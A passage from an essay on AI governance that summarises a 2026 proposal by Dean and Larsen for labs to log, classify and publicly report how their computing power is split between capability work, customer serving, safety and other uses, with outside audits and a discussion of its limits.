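A more direct approach is to make labs report how they use their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published in November, proposes this in detail. A lab would log every job on its chips, including who or what started it, how many chip-hours it used and which code and data it involved. The lab would measure different chips in a common unit, such as the H100 equivalent, and use AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs by purpose.

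Every two weeks or so, the lab would publish the totals and an outside auditor would verify them. The lab would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects outside the capability category, with larger projects more likely to be selected. Readers could then judge whether a project filed under safety looked like safety research.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the format with an example. The percentages are invented and don't describe any real lab.

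| Use of computing power | Share in the example |
|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used for training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research and development outside capability | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In a second example, the lab has agreed to slow down. Capability work, including the customer data used for training, falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers rises to 51%. Customers and capability research would compete for the same chips, so a lab that slowed its research this way could sell far more. During a shortage like the one in spring 2026, those extra sales could make a slowdown easier for a lab to afford.

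The proposal counts any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety, so training the bank's agent to report honestly would probably count as capability work. Anthropic likewise leaves mixed work out of its safety share. This strict rule suits a proposal meant to verify a slowdown, because a lab that wanted to evade the limit would be tempted to relabel capability research as safety research. However, it would understate how much a lab does for safety. Reporting mixed work as a third category would serve both purposes.

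Dean and Larsen concede that there is no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. They also expect labs to look for loopholes, such as misclassifying capability work or moving it to computers outside the system. They think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown if a lab is determined to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size would hardly affect a check on whether capability work had fallen from 66% to 20%, but it could hide a fall in the safety share from 6% to 3%.

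The most useful part of the proposal for the fourth premise is that the log would link each research job to the agent that started it, and each internal use of a model to the jobs it launched. A lab could then add up all the computing power its agents used, including for the $5,000 experiment that began with $50 of tokens, and break it down by purpose. It could also compare the share its agents devoted to safety with the staff's share from month to month, as coding revenue rose or fell.

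Publishing such figures would put a lab at some disadvantage, because rivals could learn from them how much it spends on training and when a new model might appear. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withholding most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its review. But percentages reveal less than descriptions of experiments, and Anthropic has already published two percentages for one week in July. It also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these measurements, with access to internal data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Park, checking the division of computing power would require Anthropic to publish its category definitions and let someone rerun its classifier on a random sample of jobs.
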